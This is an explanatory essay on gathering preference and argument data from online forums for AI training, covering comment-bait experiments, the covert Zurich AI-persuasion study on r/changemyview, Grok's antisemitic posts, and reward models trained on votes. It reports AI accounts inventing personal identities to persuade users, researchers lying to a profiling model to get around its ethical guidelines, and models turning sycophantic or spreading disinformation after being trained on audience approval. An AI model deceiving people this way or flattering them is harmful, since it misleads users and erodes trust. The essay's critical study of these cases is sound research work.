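The main experiment used a post on environmental justice. Each user got a version with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. A program immediately hid anything users added, so one person's comment couldn't influence the next. Facebook shows only the number of comments until someone clicks on the post.

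Comments on a post raised the share of people who opened it from about 0.25 percent to 0.30 percent. Whether the comments were supportive or opposing made no difference, which makes sense because people couldn't read them until they clicked. Opposing comments raised the rate of reactions, comments and shares by 0.009 percentage points from a base of 0.020 percent, an increase of about 43 percent, while supportive comments had no detectable effect on these. The opposing comments were not ruder on average, so their tone probably doesn't explain the result.

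In absolute terms the effect was tiny. The ads with opposing comments reached about 265,000 people and drew roughly 24 extra reactions, comments and shares, or 0.009 percent of the number of people reached. Most of these supported the original post, perhaps because people who agreed with it wanted to defend it once they saw it under attack. Donati and Song also suggest that people who disagreed may have felt less need to comment because somebody had already made their point.

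The 43 percent rise counts likes and shares as well as replies. The estimate becomes less certain under a stricter statistical test, which matters because the experiment used only 72 separate ads, but the difference between opposing and supportive comments holds up. All the posts were progressive, so every opposing comment was also conservative, and the experiment can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of conservative opinions. The program also hid new comments, so no quarrel could develop. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to two existing comments, but a staged controversy would depend on what happens after people start answering each other.

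Real users wrote all of the comments for their own reasons, so none were bait. Readers would presumably react in much the same way to a fake comment they believed was real.

Donati and Song also ran a survey experiment with 3,868 people. Opposing comments moved participants' views in a less progressive direction and reduced their donations to Color of Change by 7.2 percent. Planting such comments to collect people's opinions may therefore alter those opinions.

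### Why people reply

Mochon and Schwartz (2024), in *The confrontation effect*, found that users can engage more with political content from the other side than with content from their own. It is a little odd that people seek out and answer posts they dislike, since they generally avoid information that contradicts their beliefs. According to The Star (2024), the research included showing more than 500,000 Americans posts about gun control, Obamacare or Donald Trump. *Rage clicks*, an announcement from Mochon's employer, Tulane University, attributes the effect largely to outrage.

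This is easier to reconcile with the other results if people express agreement and disagreement differently. A reader can show agreement by pressing "like", but has to write something to explain what is wrong with a post. That would explain why ragebait on X gained replies faster than other posts but likes at about the same rate. Donati and Song's first campaign fits the same pattern. People in conservative areas were less likely than people in liberal areas to react to the progressive posts with a click (7.5 percent against 10) but more likely to comment (1.3 percent against 0.8). The areas differ in other ways too, and people who comment are not typical of everyone who sees a post.

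The reaction a reply gets can encourage more replies. Qi and colleagues cite earlier research in which likes and reposts led people to express more outrage later. If a site favours posts with many comments, the quarrel also reaches new people, some of whom join in. It can therefore continue even if the person who posted the bait persuades no one and stops posting.

Anger leads people to reply, but not necessarily to explain their views. Under the average post in Donati and Song's first campaign, fewer than one in five comments included a reason for the commenter's position, and fewer than half were civil. That is a poor yield for a developer who wants argument data. A forum such as r/changemyview, where people go to argue, would probably be a better source than the comments under a Facebook advertisement.

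### Asking for controversy openly

A developer can also make a provocative request without baiting people, by saying what the replies are for. In June 2025, Elon Musk, who owned both X and the AI company xAI, asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training xAI's chatbot, Grok. He wanted things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

The replies were an unreliable source of facts. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found numerous false statements among them. People wrote that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* also reported Holocaust denial. Neither article counted the false replies, so they don't show how much of the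 material was usable.

The wording of the request must have attracted people who already thought respectable sources were hiding the truth. Announcing the purpose may have made this worse, because anyone who wanted Grok to repeat a claim now knew where to post it, whether or not they could support it. This is an argument for disguise, since people can't try to steer a model they don't know they are training. But disguise wouldn't have made the people who believed these claims better informed.

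A few weeks later, on July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed the instructions it had given the chatbot, not the replies to Musk, so the episode may not show what such replies do to a model. Willison (2025) quoted the @grok account as saying that the company had traced the posts to particular lines in the prompt. These included instructions to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging, and to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. According to the account, the instructions together led Grok to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hateful ones.

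At least one of those threads seems to have started with bait. Czopek notes that some of Grok's antisemitic posts followed a message in which a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Experts told Czopek that Grok's training material, which included posts from X, had probably also contributed. But they were talking about its training in general, and neither their explanation nor xAI's shows that the company trained Grok on the "divisive facts".

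## The covert experiment on r/changemyview

The closest documented case to secretly provoking people for argument data is an experiment by University of Zurich researchers, who ran AI accounts on r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling its users or moderators. They measured how persuasive the AI comments were by counting deltas, which users award to comments that change their view.

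### The forum and its deltas

r/changemyview has almost four million members. Every comment that answers a post directly must challenge at least part of the poster's view, but replies further down may agree. A poster can award several deltas, including to those replies.

The researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reprints a discussion about teachers' pay. The poster wanted higher salaries for teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. One commenter objected that English teachers would resent better-paid physics teachers, and won a delta. A reply further down in another exchange asked why schools shouldn't raise everyone's pay instead, and won a second delta.

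Earlier studies of AI persuasion mostly relied on paid participants who knew researchers were observing them, whereas people on r/changemyview were discussing their own opinions for their own reasons.

### How the AI accounts worked

A program filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. These two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

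The third condition used only GPT-4o, which the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on comments that had won deltas before the experiment. They hoped this would teach it the forum's style and unwritten norms.

For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked one by comparing them in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

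Many of these comments included made-up personal histories. The CMV Mod Team, which runs the forum, listed accounts in *META* (2025) that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to The Decoder, another account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

According to the draft, users never said they suspected that AI had written the comments. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reported that the researchers started 34 accounts and that 21 of them were shadow-banned within two weeks, meaning that other users could no longer see their posts.

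### What the delta rates show

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Fine-tuned on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

If each AI condition had about a third of the posts, the personalized comments received roughly 29 deltas and the generic ones 27. Profiling the posters, among the most invasive parts of the study, therefore made no measurable difference.

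The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison between the AI conditions, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human commenters. The human baseline includes anyone who replied directly to a post, even if they spent thirty seconds on the reply. In *do not worry about ethical implications*, the political scientist Munger objects that the draft does not control for effort or truth. The models could invent whatever experience suited the argument, which gave them an advantage over people arguing from their own lives.

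The draft partly addresses the question of effort by comparing the AI conditions with users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalized condition had a higher delta rate than 99 percent of them. The invented experiences could still explain this result.

The researchers counted a human comment as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, even if the delta went to someone else's reply. In the thread on teachers' pay, the comment that opened the second exchange would count as a success. This rule can only raise the human figure, so it can't explain why the AI accounts did better.

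Missing posts are a bigger problem. The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that later disappeared, which left 478. Munger argues that the missing posts could explain the entire effect if the most persuasive comments were the ones that survived. For instance, a poster who enjoyed changing his mind might leave the thread up, while one who felt attacked might delete it.

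Rough arithmetic suggests that deletion can't explain the whole gap with the human baseline. The rates in the table imply about 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts. Even if no comment on the other 583 posts won a delta, the overall rate would be 6.6 percent, more than twice the human baseline. But it's unclear from the draft whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts. If it does, the human rate would need a similar correction.

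News reports often gave totals based on a different number of comments. According to 404 Media, the researchers told Reddit users that the experiment's comments had earned 137 deltas. The Decoder put the number of comments at 1,783, which makes the rate 7.7 percent. These totals probably include comments on deleted posts and comments written after the draft, which describes the experiment as still running.

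Subtracting the draft's 478 comments and roughly 70 deltas from the totals leaves about 1,300 comments with 67 deltas, a rate of about 5 percent. Reddit may have hidden the accounts that posted some of these comments, in which case few people could have seen them. Even so, 17 or 18 percent probably overestimates how often a typical AI comment on the forum won a delta.

AI can plausibly argue better than most people on the forum. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in four experiments with typed conversations. But posters on r/changemyview ask strangers to argue with them, which most people don't do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot that quietly argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing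 suspicion. After eight weeks, it had moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as far as a single openly persuasive conversation did.

### The model trained on past winners

The researchers fine-tuned one model on comments that had changed someone's mind, and it won deltas about half as often as the models without this training. This result matters most to anyone who wants to train AI on online arguments.

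The gap is probably real, but it is based on about 14 deltas in the fine-tuned condition and 27 in the generic one. It also may not be due to the fine-tuning, because the generic condition drew its candidates from three models while the fine-tuned condition used only GPT-4o, so Claude or Llama may have written the better replies. A fairer test would have compared the fine-tuned GPT-4o with the ordinary version.

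Imitation may also have been the wrong way to use the data. People on the forum rarely win deltas, and a model that learns to write like them could pick up their weaknesses along with their strengths. The draft mentions training only on winning comments, which wouldn't show the model how they differed from losing ones. The researchers didn't try training a reward model on pairs of winning and losing comments instead. Their result shows that copying successful arguments doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive, but the deltas may still have contained useful information. Even the fine-tuned model won them about three times as often as the human baseline.

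### Approval, exposure and withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, but the university described only a review that led to non-binding advice. An ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarization. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reported that the committee had no power to reject a study.

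The moderators also say that during the experiment, the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had reviewed to personalized and fine-tuned ones without consulting the committee again.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the instructions for the model that profiled posters. The researchers told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it should not worry about ethics or privacy. This was false, since the users did not know the study existed. Munger thinks the researchers lied to the model to get around its built-in ethical guidelines.

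The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after finishing the experiment. They admitted and apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified it. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university replied that it had issued the principal investigator a formal warning but could not forbid publication. It also considered the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress.

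On April 26 the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced formal legal demands and said Reddit had banned the accounts. Amy Bruckman, a Georgia Tech professor who studies online communities, told The Atlantic it was the worst ethics violation she had seen in internet research. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quoted another researcher, Sara Gilbert, who asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

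Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told The Washington Post that he felt violated, though he thought the researchers had meant well. Another moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderation team gladly gives data to researchers, especially those who ask first. The moderators objected to researchers "actively manipulating members" instead of observing them.

The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that people who know about an experiment don't behave as they would towards a real manipulator. That is a fair point, but a study can get consent and still withhold some details. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants agreed to take part but didn't learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

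Within days of the announcement, the researchers decided not to publish. By late May they had apologized again, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), and Reddit was working on better ways to verify that users are human. The researchers never made their names public. One of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

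The university later told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers, because the lead researcher had left in September and begun the experiment only afterwards. This fits poorly with the formal warning the university had issued to the principal investigator, as if the project were its own.

### What the AI comments contained

Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts. The model labeled 43 percent as making a first-person claim to an identity, such as being a lawyer, an immigrant or a survivor of something. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience, but only 4 percent to formal credentials. Three quarters cited outside material such as laws or research.

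Of the comments, 93 percent disagreed with the poster or corrected something, and 73 percent conceded a point or partly agreed. Jaidka and Ahmed compare these figures with earlier studies of human comments on the forum, which found fewer appeals to authority and a more even balance of agreement and disagreement. But the forum requires direct answers to challenge the poster, so a high rate of disagreement is expected. The comparison also leaves out human comments from the same threads, and those might have looked more similar.

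Some of the labels look too broad. Jaidka and Ahmed count 46 percent of comments as referring to the poster's identity, but their examples include comments that merely mention teenagers or American tourists. They also searched for eight kinds of reasoning error and describe confirmation bias as especially common, but they found it in 24 percent of comments, less often than four of the other errors. The most common error, found in 44 percent of comments, was judging how often something happens from vivid examples.

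The archive doesn't show which condition produced each comment, so researchers can't use it to tell whether personalization led the models to invent more life stories. Jaidka and Ahmed also didn't test whether comments with such stories won more deltas, which leaves unresolved Munger's suspicion that the comments persuaded people largely because of the lies.

### Answering arguments and starting them

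The Zurich study was disguised elicitation, because the researchers hid their purpose and wrote comments that posters answered with deltas. But the posters started the arguments by choosing the topics, stating their views and inviting people to attack them. A developer who used bait would choose the topic and write the opening opinion, and the people who replied might not have wanted an argument.

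The researchers also weren't trying to find out what people prefer. A language model compared the 16 candidate replies and the researchers posted only one, so no user compared two of them, and the deltas were argument data rather than preference pairs.

Nobody has reported that the researchers trained a model on the deltas their accounts won. The deltas used to fine-tune their model came from existing discussions.

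## What votes and replies teach a model about preferences

A delta has a fairly clear meaning. Upvotes are much more plentiful but harder to interpret, since people give them for many reasons and the site keeps only the total.

### One thread, several kinds of vote

Suppose someone posts that guests who take off their shoes are being rude, and five people reply. Net votes are upvotes minus downvotes.

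| Reply | Posted after | Net votes | Why people voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shoes off. This isn't hard." | 10 minutes | 210 | They agree |
| A joke about the holes in the writer's socks | 1 hour | 340 | It amuses them |
| A jab at a rival city, where people supposedly keep their shoes on | 2 hours | 90 | Loyalty to their own city |
| An explanation of how customs differ, with advice to ask the host | 5 hours | 60 | It is a good answer |
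| A story about a baby who licks the floor | 6 hours | 12 | A few people like it, and the original poster awards it a delta |

The last column exists only because the thread is invented. A developer who downloaded a real thread would get the first three columns and perhaps the delta.

The joke has nearly six times as many votes as the careful explanation, but the people who upvoted it may not think it answers the question better. The first reply would be more useful to someone studying what most readers believe about shoes, and the fourth to someone building a helpful chatbot. The baby story has the fewest votes, although it is the only reply known to have changed someone's mind.

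Angry replies are even harder to use. The jab at the rival city would probably attract many, and each would show that a reader cared enough to write. But the number of replies doesn't show which side people took. In Qi and colleagues' study of ragebait on X, nearly half of the replies to provocative posts were positive in tone.

### From votes to pairs

To turn votes into preference data, a developer pairs replies to the same post and labels the one with more net votes in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. Five replies make ten pairs. The joke is labeled chosen in all four of its pairs, and the baby story is rejected in all four of its own. The labels don't include the margin, so a 340 to 12 result is recorded the same way as 61 to 60.

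Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used such pairs at Anthropic to reduce the number of expensive human comparisons they needed. They trained reward models first on millions of public pairs and then on a small number of pairs for the target task. The public data included 5.8 million training pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million from Reddit, some of them from r/changemyview. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, where the researchers treated the version of a page after an editor undid suspected vandalism as better than the version before.

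For StackExchange, they ignored small differences in popularity by scoring each answer as

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number

and adding 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with 3 and 4 upvotes both score 2, so they can't form a pair. An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and beats them both.

The extra training helped models with more than about a billion parameters (their adjustable numbers) learn from fewer examples, even on tasks mostly unrelated to forums, such as judging summaries. The models benefited more when the researchers replaced the forum's rankings with cruder labels of "good" and "bad". With 500 pairs for the final task, the cruder labels improved accuracy by about 5 percent on average. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on rankings later had to unlearn some of them.

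In a test with an artificial ranking of 676 symbols, models first learned a scrambled version of the ranking and then the correct one. The more scrambled the first version was, the less it helped, and beyond a certain point it was worse than no earlier training. Votes from a community whose tastes differ greatly from those of the intended users could presumably do similar damage.

Vote totals also depend on timing, because early comments stay visible for longer and tend to collect more votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in early 2023, therefore includes a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score, since its lead can't be due to a head start.

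In the thread about shoes, this rule eliminates nine of the ten pairs. Only the joke overtook an earlier reply, so the one remaining pair records the joke as preferred to "Shoes off. This isn't hard." The rule corrects for exposure but doesn't separate votes for amusement from votes for quality.

The dataset contains about 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit forums, including 41,646 from r/changemyview. The researchers mostly chose forums where people value helpful answers, such as cooking and engineering forums. A model trained on all the forums predicted the preferred comment 72 to 73 percent of the time. However, the researchers warn that a model trained on cooking questions will do poorly on questions about cars. They also note that a visibly high score attracts more votes, so the total may differ from what the same people would have chosen independently. A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*,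 adds data from StackExchange.

### Fifteen million pairs from StackExchange

The largest of these projects, *WorldPM*, tested whether forum votes become more useful as their number grows. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, began by comparing three forums. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each forum, then tested how often the resulting reward models picked the better of two answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

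| Training data | Votes by Chatbot Arena users | Questions with checkable answers | RMB benchmark | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 |

StackExchange did best on every test, and votes on mathematics answers alone were nearly as useful as votes on everything. Reddit did worst on RMB, with a score of 59.5, but that benchmark relies mainly on GPT-4's judgments, which people then check. The score therefore shows that Reddit's votes are a poor guide to GPT-4's choices, and doesn't measure how well they reflect what Reddit users like. Reddit also did badly at predicting people's votes on Chatbot Arena, though it beat Quora on two of the four tests.

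Wang and colleagues raised the RMB score of a reward model trained on Quora votes from 66.1 to 76.1 by deleting every pair in which an existing reward model disagreed with the vote. The same filter made almost no difference for StackExchange. Quora's votes may have been noisier, but the filter could also have raised the score by training the new model to imitate the existing one, since it keeps only votes that match the existing model's judgments. The remaining pairs would teach that imitation even if Quora users had voted at random.

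The researchers also trained models on the pairs that the filter had removed. These models scored only about 25 on RMB, roughly the reverse of the result for models trained on the surviving pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the removed votes reflect genuine preferences and that developers shouldn't treat them as noise. But random votes could have produced the same result, because the filter removes exactly the votes that contradict the old model. The safer conclusion is that filtering replaces the forum's preferences with the filter's criteria, which would be a serious problem for anyone studying a disagreement.

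Next, the researchers collected about 15 million pairs from StackExchange and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They tracked the test loss, which is the average penalty for wrong or unsure predictions on new pairs.

- On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as a well-written reply that misses the question, the loss fell steadily for models of every size as the training data grew.
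- On questions with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, the largest model improved consistently. The 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none.
- On subjective tests, where the label was simply which answer a person or GPT-4 preferred, the loss soon levelled off or even rose.

Length may explain part of the subjective result. Longer answers tend to get more votes on StackExchange, and the models learned this pattern quickly. Early in training, they were right about 82 percent of the time when the longer answer had won but only 57 percent when the shorter one had. With more data, they relied less on length and got better at pairs where the shorter answer had won. But if the people or AI models who judged the answers in a subjective test favour long ones, a reward model that stops favouring them will score lower on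 it. After adjusting for length and formatting, Wang and colleagues found that the largest model mostly did better than the 7-billion-parameter one. More data still didn't help, and they leave the reason open.

Training on the votes still helped prepare the model to learn from other data. When the researchers trained the 72-billion-parameter model further on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, it correctly predicted 66.7 percent of Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 64.8 percent for a model that had skipped the StackExchange votes. With 800,000 comparisons, the advantage shrank to 0.8 percentage points. Forum votes seem to work best as a supplement when carefully made comparisons are scarce.

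Wang and colleagues end by arguing that neural networks will understand human preferences only when developers "stop teaching them through conscious labeling" and use people's natural choices instead. This argument would appeal to someone considering disguised elicitation, but it fits poorly with their own results. Millions of natural choices brought no clear improvement on subjective questions, and the same discussion recommends better annotation for such questions.

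*WorldPM* gives only indirect evidence about contested values, since its subjective tests ask which chatbot answer someone liked, and few of those answers concern abortion or immigration. It does suggest that developers can't settle a difference in taste by collecting more votes from one side. Suppose 60 percent of a group prefers reply A to reply B. If a reward model learns from their individual choices, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is

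r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A million votes measure this gap more precisely than a hundred, but the result still describes only the people who voted. Pairs made from vote totals contain even less information, because they record that A won and omit the 40 percent of voters who preferred B.

*WorldPM* does not test the effect of bait, because it does not compare provocative threads with calm ones. Most StackExchange users ask questions because they want answers, and moderators remove replies with little substance. The three forums also differ in their topics, rules and users, any of which could explain the gaps between their results.

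### Whose preferences a single score represents

A reward model gives each answer one number, even when people disagree about the answer. Lambert connects this to a problem in voting theory. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a handful of reasonable conditions. Lambert's lecture lists this result among the limits of the theory behind preference data.

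Three readers of the shoe thread are enough to show the difficulty:

- Reader 1 ranks the explanation first, then the joke, then the baby story.
- Reader 2 ranks the joke first, then the baby story, then the explanation.
- Reader 3 ranks the baby story first, then the explanation, then the joke.

Two of the three voters prefer the explanation to the joke, two prefer the joke to the baby story, and two prefer the baby story to the explanation. These majority preferences form a circle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. The best fit under the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three replies the same score, which is also the result if nobody had a preference.

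One partial solution is to include the name of the community each preference came from when training the model. *ComPO* (2024) describes doing this with a dataset of Reddit preference pairs. Human and AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those of models without this information. The approach allows different answers for different communities, which makes sense when forums have different norms, but it doesn't help much when people disagree within a single forum.

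Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose views the usual single score favours. Elle had seven openly available reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's opinions overall depended mostly on the model. But the ranking of groups by how well the scores matched their opinions was largely the same across models, with people from the American South and those with less formal education near the top. Elle found no evidence that prompts asking for another group's perspective removed the bias.

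Three of the seven models came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so the agreement among the models is less surprising than it sounds. Developers train reward models to score chatbot answers, so the models' scores for bare survey options may be a poor measure of the opinions they would reward in a conversation.

### How reward models exaggerate small habits

Reward models can also turn a slight tendency in the data into a strong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train many reward models. Annotators had picked the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when the other had none.

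The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one such feature (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness). People slightly disliked these features on average (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model's choices clearly favoured them (+0.36). Across reward models and chatbots used as judges, the model's choice differed from that of the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. Adding training pairs in which the padded or vague answer was labelled as worse reduced this to 32.5 percent.

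If forum users upvote jokes a little more often than careful answers, a reward model could learn to favour jokes far more than the users do. Bharadwaj and colleagues' remedy requires the developer to know which feature is the problem. Bulleted lists are easy to spot, but a reader who doesn't know the community may not recognise loyalty to a city or a political party.

### Forums that vote on right and wrong

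On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. These verdicts are less ambiguous than upvotes because they answer a specific moral question. Scruples, a dataset from 2020, contains 32,000 of these stories with about 625,000 verdicts. Delphi, a 2021 model that judged short descriptions of actions, was trained partly on Scruples. Users of its public demonstration soon found that rewording a question could reverse the model's verdict.

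Askell and colleagues left r/AmItheAsshole out of their Reddit data because it overlapped with one of their tests, Commonsense Morality, not because they distrusted the forum's verdicts. Training on the forum could have exposed the model to the test answers.

More recently, researchers have used the forum to test chatbots for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In 2025 a group led by Myra Cheng gave chatbots stories by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and found that the chatbots often excused them. The test uses the forum's verdict as the correct answer. That is reasonable when nearly everyone agrees, but the forum's members, like the chatbot, have read only one side of the story.

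Some of the stories may also be invented. Readers have no way to check an account of a ruined wedding, and the Zurich experiment showed that made-up life stories can go unnoticed on a similar forum. Verdicts on an invented story can still be useful, because readers can judge the situation as described. The Moral Machine's players, for example, judged dilemmas they knew were all invented.

The greater problem is that people who want attention have reason to invent stories about, say, an outrageous mother-in-law, or to balance the details so that readers argue over them. A model trained on the verdicts might then learn a lot about dramatic betrayals but little about ordinary disagreements, such as those over the washing-up. A developer who wrote such stories as bait could choose more ordinary topics, but would also decide which facts readers saw.

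### Learning from the words of a reply

A developer can ignore votes and use what people write, as in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025). A language model turns a post, such as an explanation of why a cast-iron pan is best for steak, into a question the post might answer, such as how to cook a steak. It discards questions that the post doesn't answer. The model being trained then writes several answers to each remaining question. A second model scores them using the original post as a reference, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair.

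This data was used for preference tuning, which trains a model that can already follow instructions to favour one kind of answer over another. After an adjustment for length, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on it was preferred to GPT-4 Turbo in 35.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 26.6 percent for the same model tuned on pairs from an existing set of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so this is an improvement by an AI model's standards.

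The quality of the posts made little difference. With 3,200 pairs the model won about 20 percent of comparisons, and with 25,600 it won 31 or 32 percent, whether the posts were rated high quality, rated low quality or not filtered at all. This may not hold for messy forum replies, because Tan and colleagues mostly used informative text, such as web pages, encyclopedia articles and StackExchange posts. Even a poor explanation of how to cook steak contains some information about the subject.

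The method would treat each angry commenter who replies to bait as the authority on the question. One reply would teach the model that shoes belong at the door, and the next would teach it the opposite. Votes at least combine many readers' reactions, whereas a reply gives only the view of whoever happened to write it.

### Models trained to win an audience

Several experiments have trained language models on audience reactions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o mini played twenty readers with different personalities, who each gave their thoughts and chose a version. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the winning versions. In a second arrangement, the model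 also learned to predict the readers' thoughts, so it received something like replies as well as votes.

On social media, Qwen gained most from the second arrangement. Its posts beat the untrained model's 57.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were equally good. The share of posts that GPT-4o flagged as containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. The paper is best known for this 188.6 percent increase, which looks less dramatic beside the original figures. One such post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78.

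Llama's social media posts also became more popular, but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. In the other settings, both models became somewhat less honest or more inflammatory. For instance, 7.23 percent of Qwen's campaign statements contained disinformation after the second kind of training, up from 5.70 percent.

The experiment shows that training a model to please an audience can make it less truthful, even when it is instructed to be truthful. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the audience, because El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen versions would have been a useful control. The readers were also simulated, although human readers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

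In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings during reinforcement learning, the last step of RLHF. It thought this new reward had helped weaken the main one, which had kept flattery in check. Since the update included several changes, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. But OpenAI acknowledged that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and people gave these ratings in the course of ordinary use, much as they upvote a comment.

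Votes in a forum quarrel might reward different behaviour than ChatGPT ratings do, because a ChatGPT user rates an answer to their own question, while forum voters often watch someone else lose an argument. A model trained on their votes could flatter the crowd and be rude to the person it is answering.

### Models trained on popular or toxic text

Reactions can also determine which text a model learns to imitate. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this through continual pre-training, which further trains an existing model to predict the next word of new text. They drew on a million posts from X. Their "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. They trained each of four small models on about 1.2 million tokens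 of either junk or control posts, then briefly trained it to follow instructions.

Training on the junk clearly harmed the models. On a set of difficult school science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 72.1 after training on the control posts and 57.2 after training on the junk. On a test of finding and using information in long texts, its score fell from 89.7 to 71. The models trained on junk often answered without reasoning first. Ten times as much instruction training afterwards repaired only part of the damage.

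Because the junk posts were both short and popular, the researchers tested the two properties separately. Selecting posts by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points, compared with 10 points for length alone. Length mattered more for long texts. Popular posts seem to do harm for some reason besides brevity, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

Other results are less convincing. A score for compliance with harmful requests was 61.4 before the training, 68 after training on the control posts and 88.8 after training on junk, so some of the harm came from further training of any kind. The paper also reports more "psychopathy" on a personality test. When the researchers instead defined junk as sensational or superficial writing, this score was 46.1 with 100 percent junk, 9.3 with 80 percent and 25.8 with none, which is too erratic to show much about the effect of junk.

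The study is relevant because a developer might train a model on the most popular replies in a staged quarrel. But the popular posts on X weren't necessarily provocative, and the model copied their text without learning which of two posts people preferred. A reward model trained on the same reactions might fail in other ways.

Bad text can even be useful if it is included earlier, during pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers pre-trained small language models on clean text mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. As expected, models trained on more 4chan posts produced more toxic text when nothing was done to prevent it.

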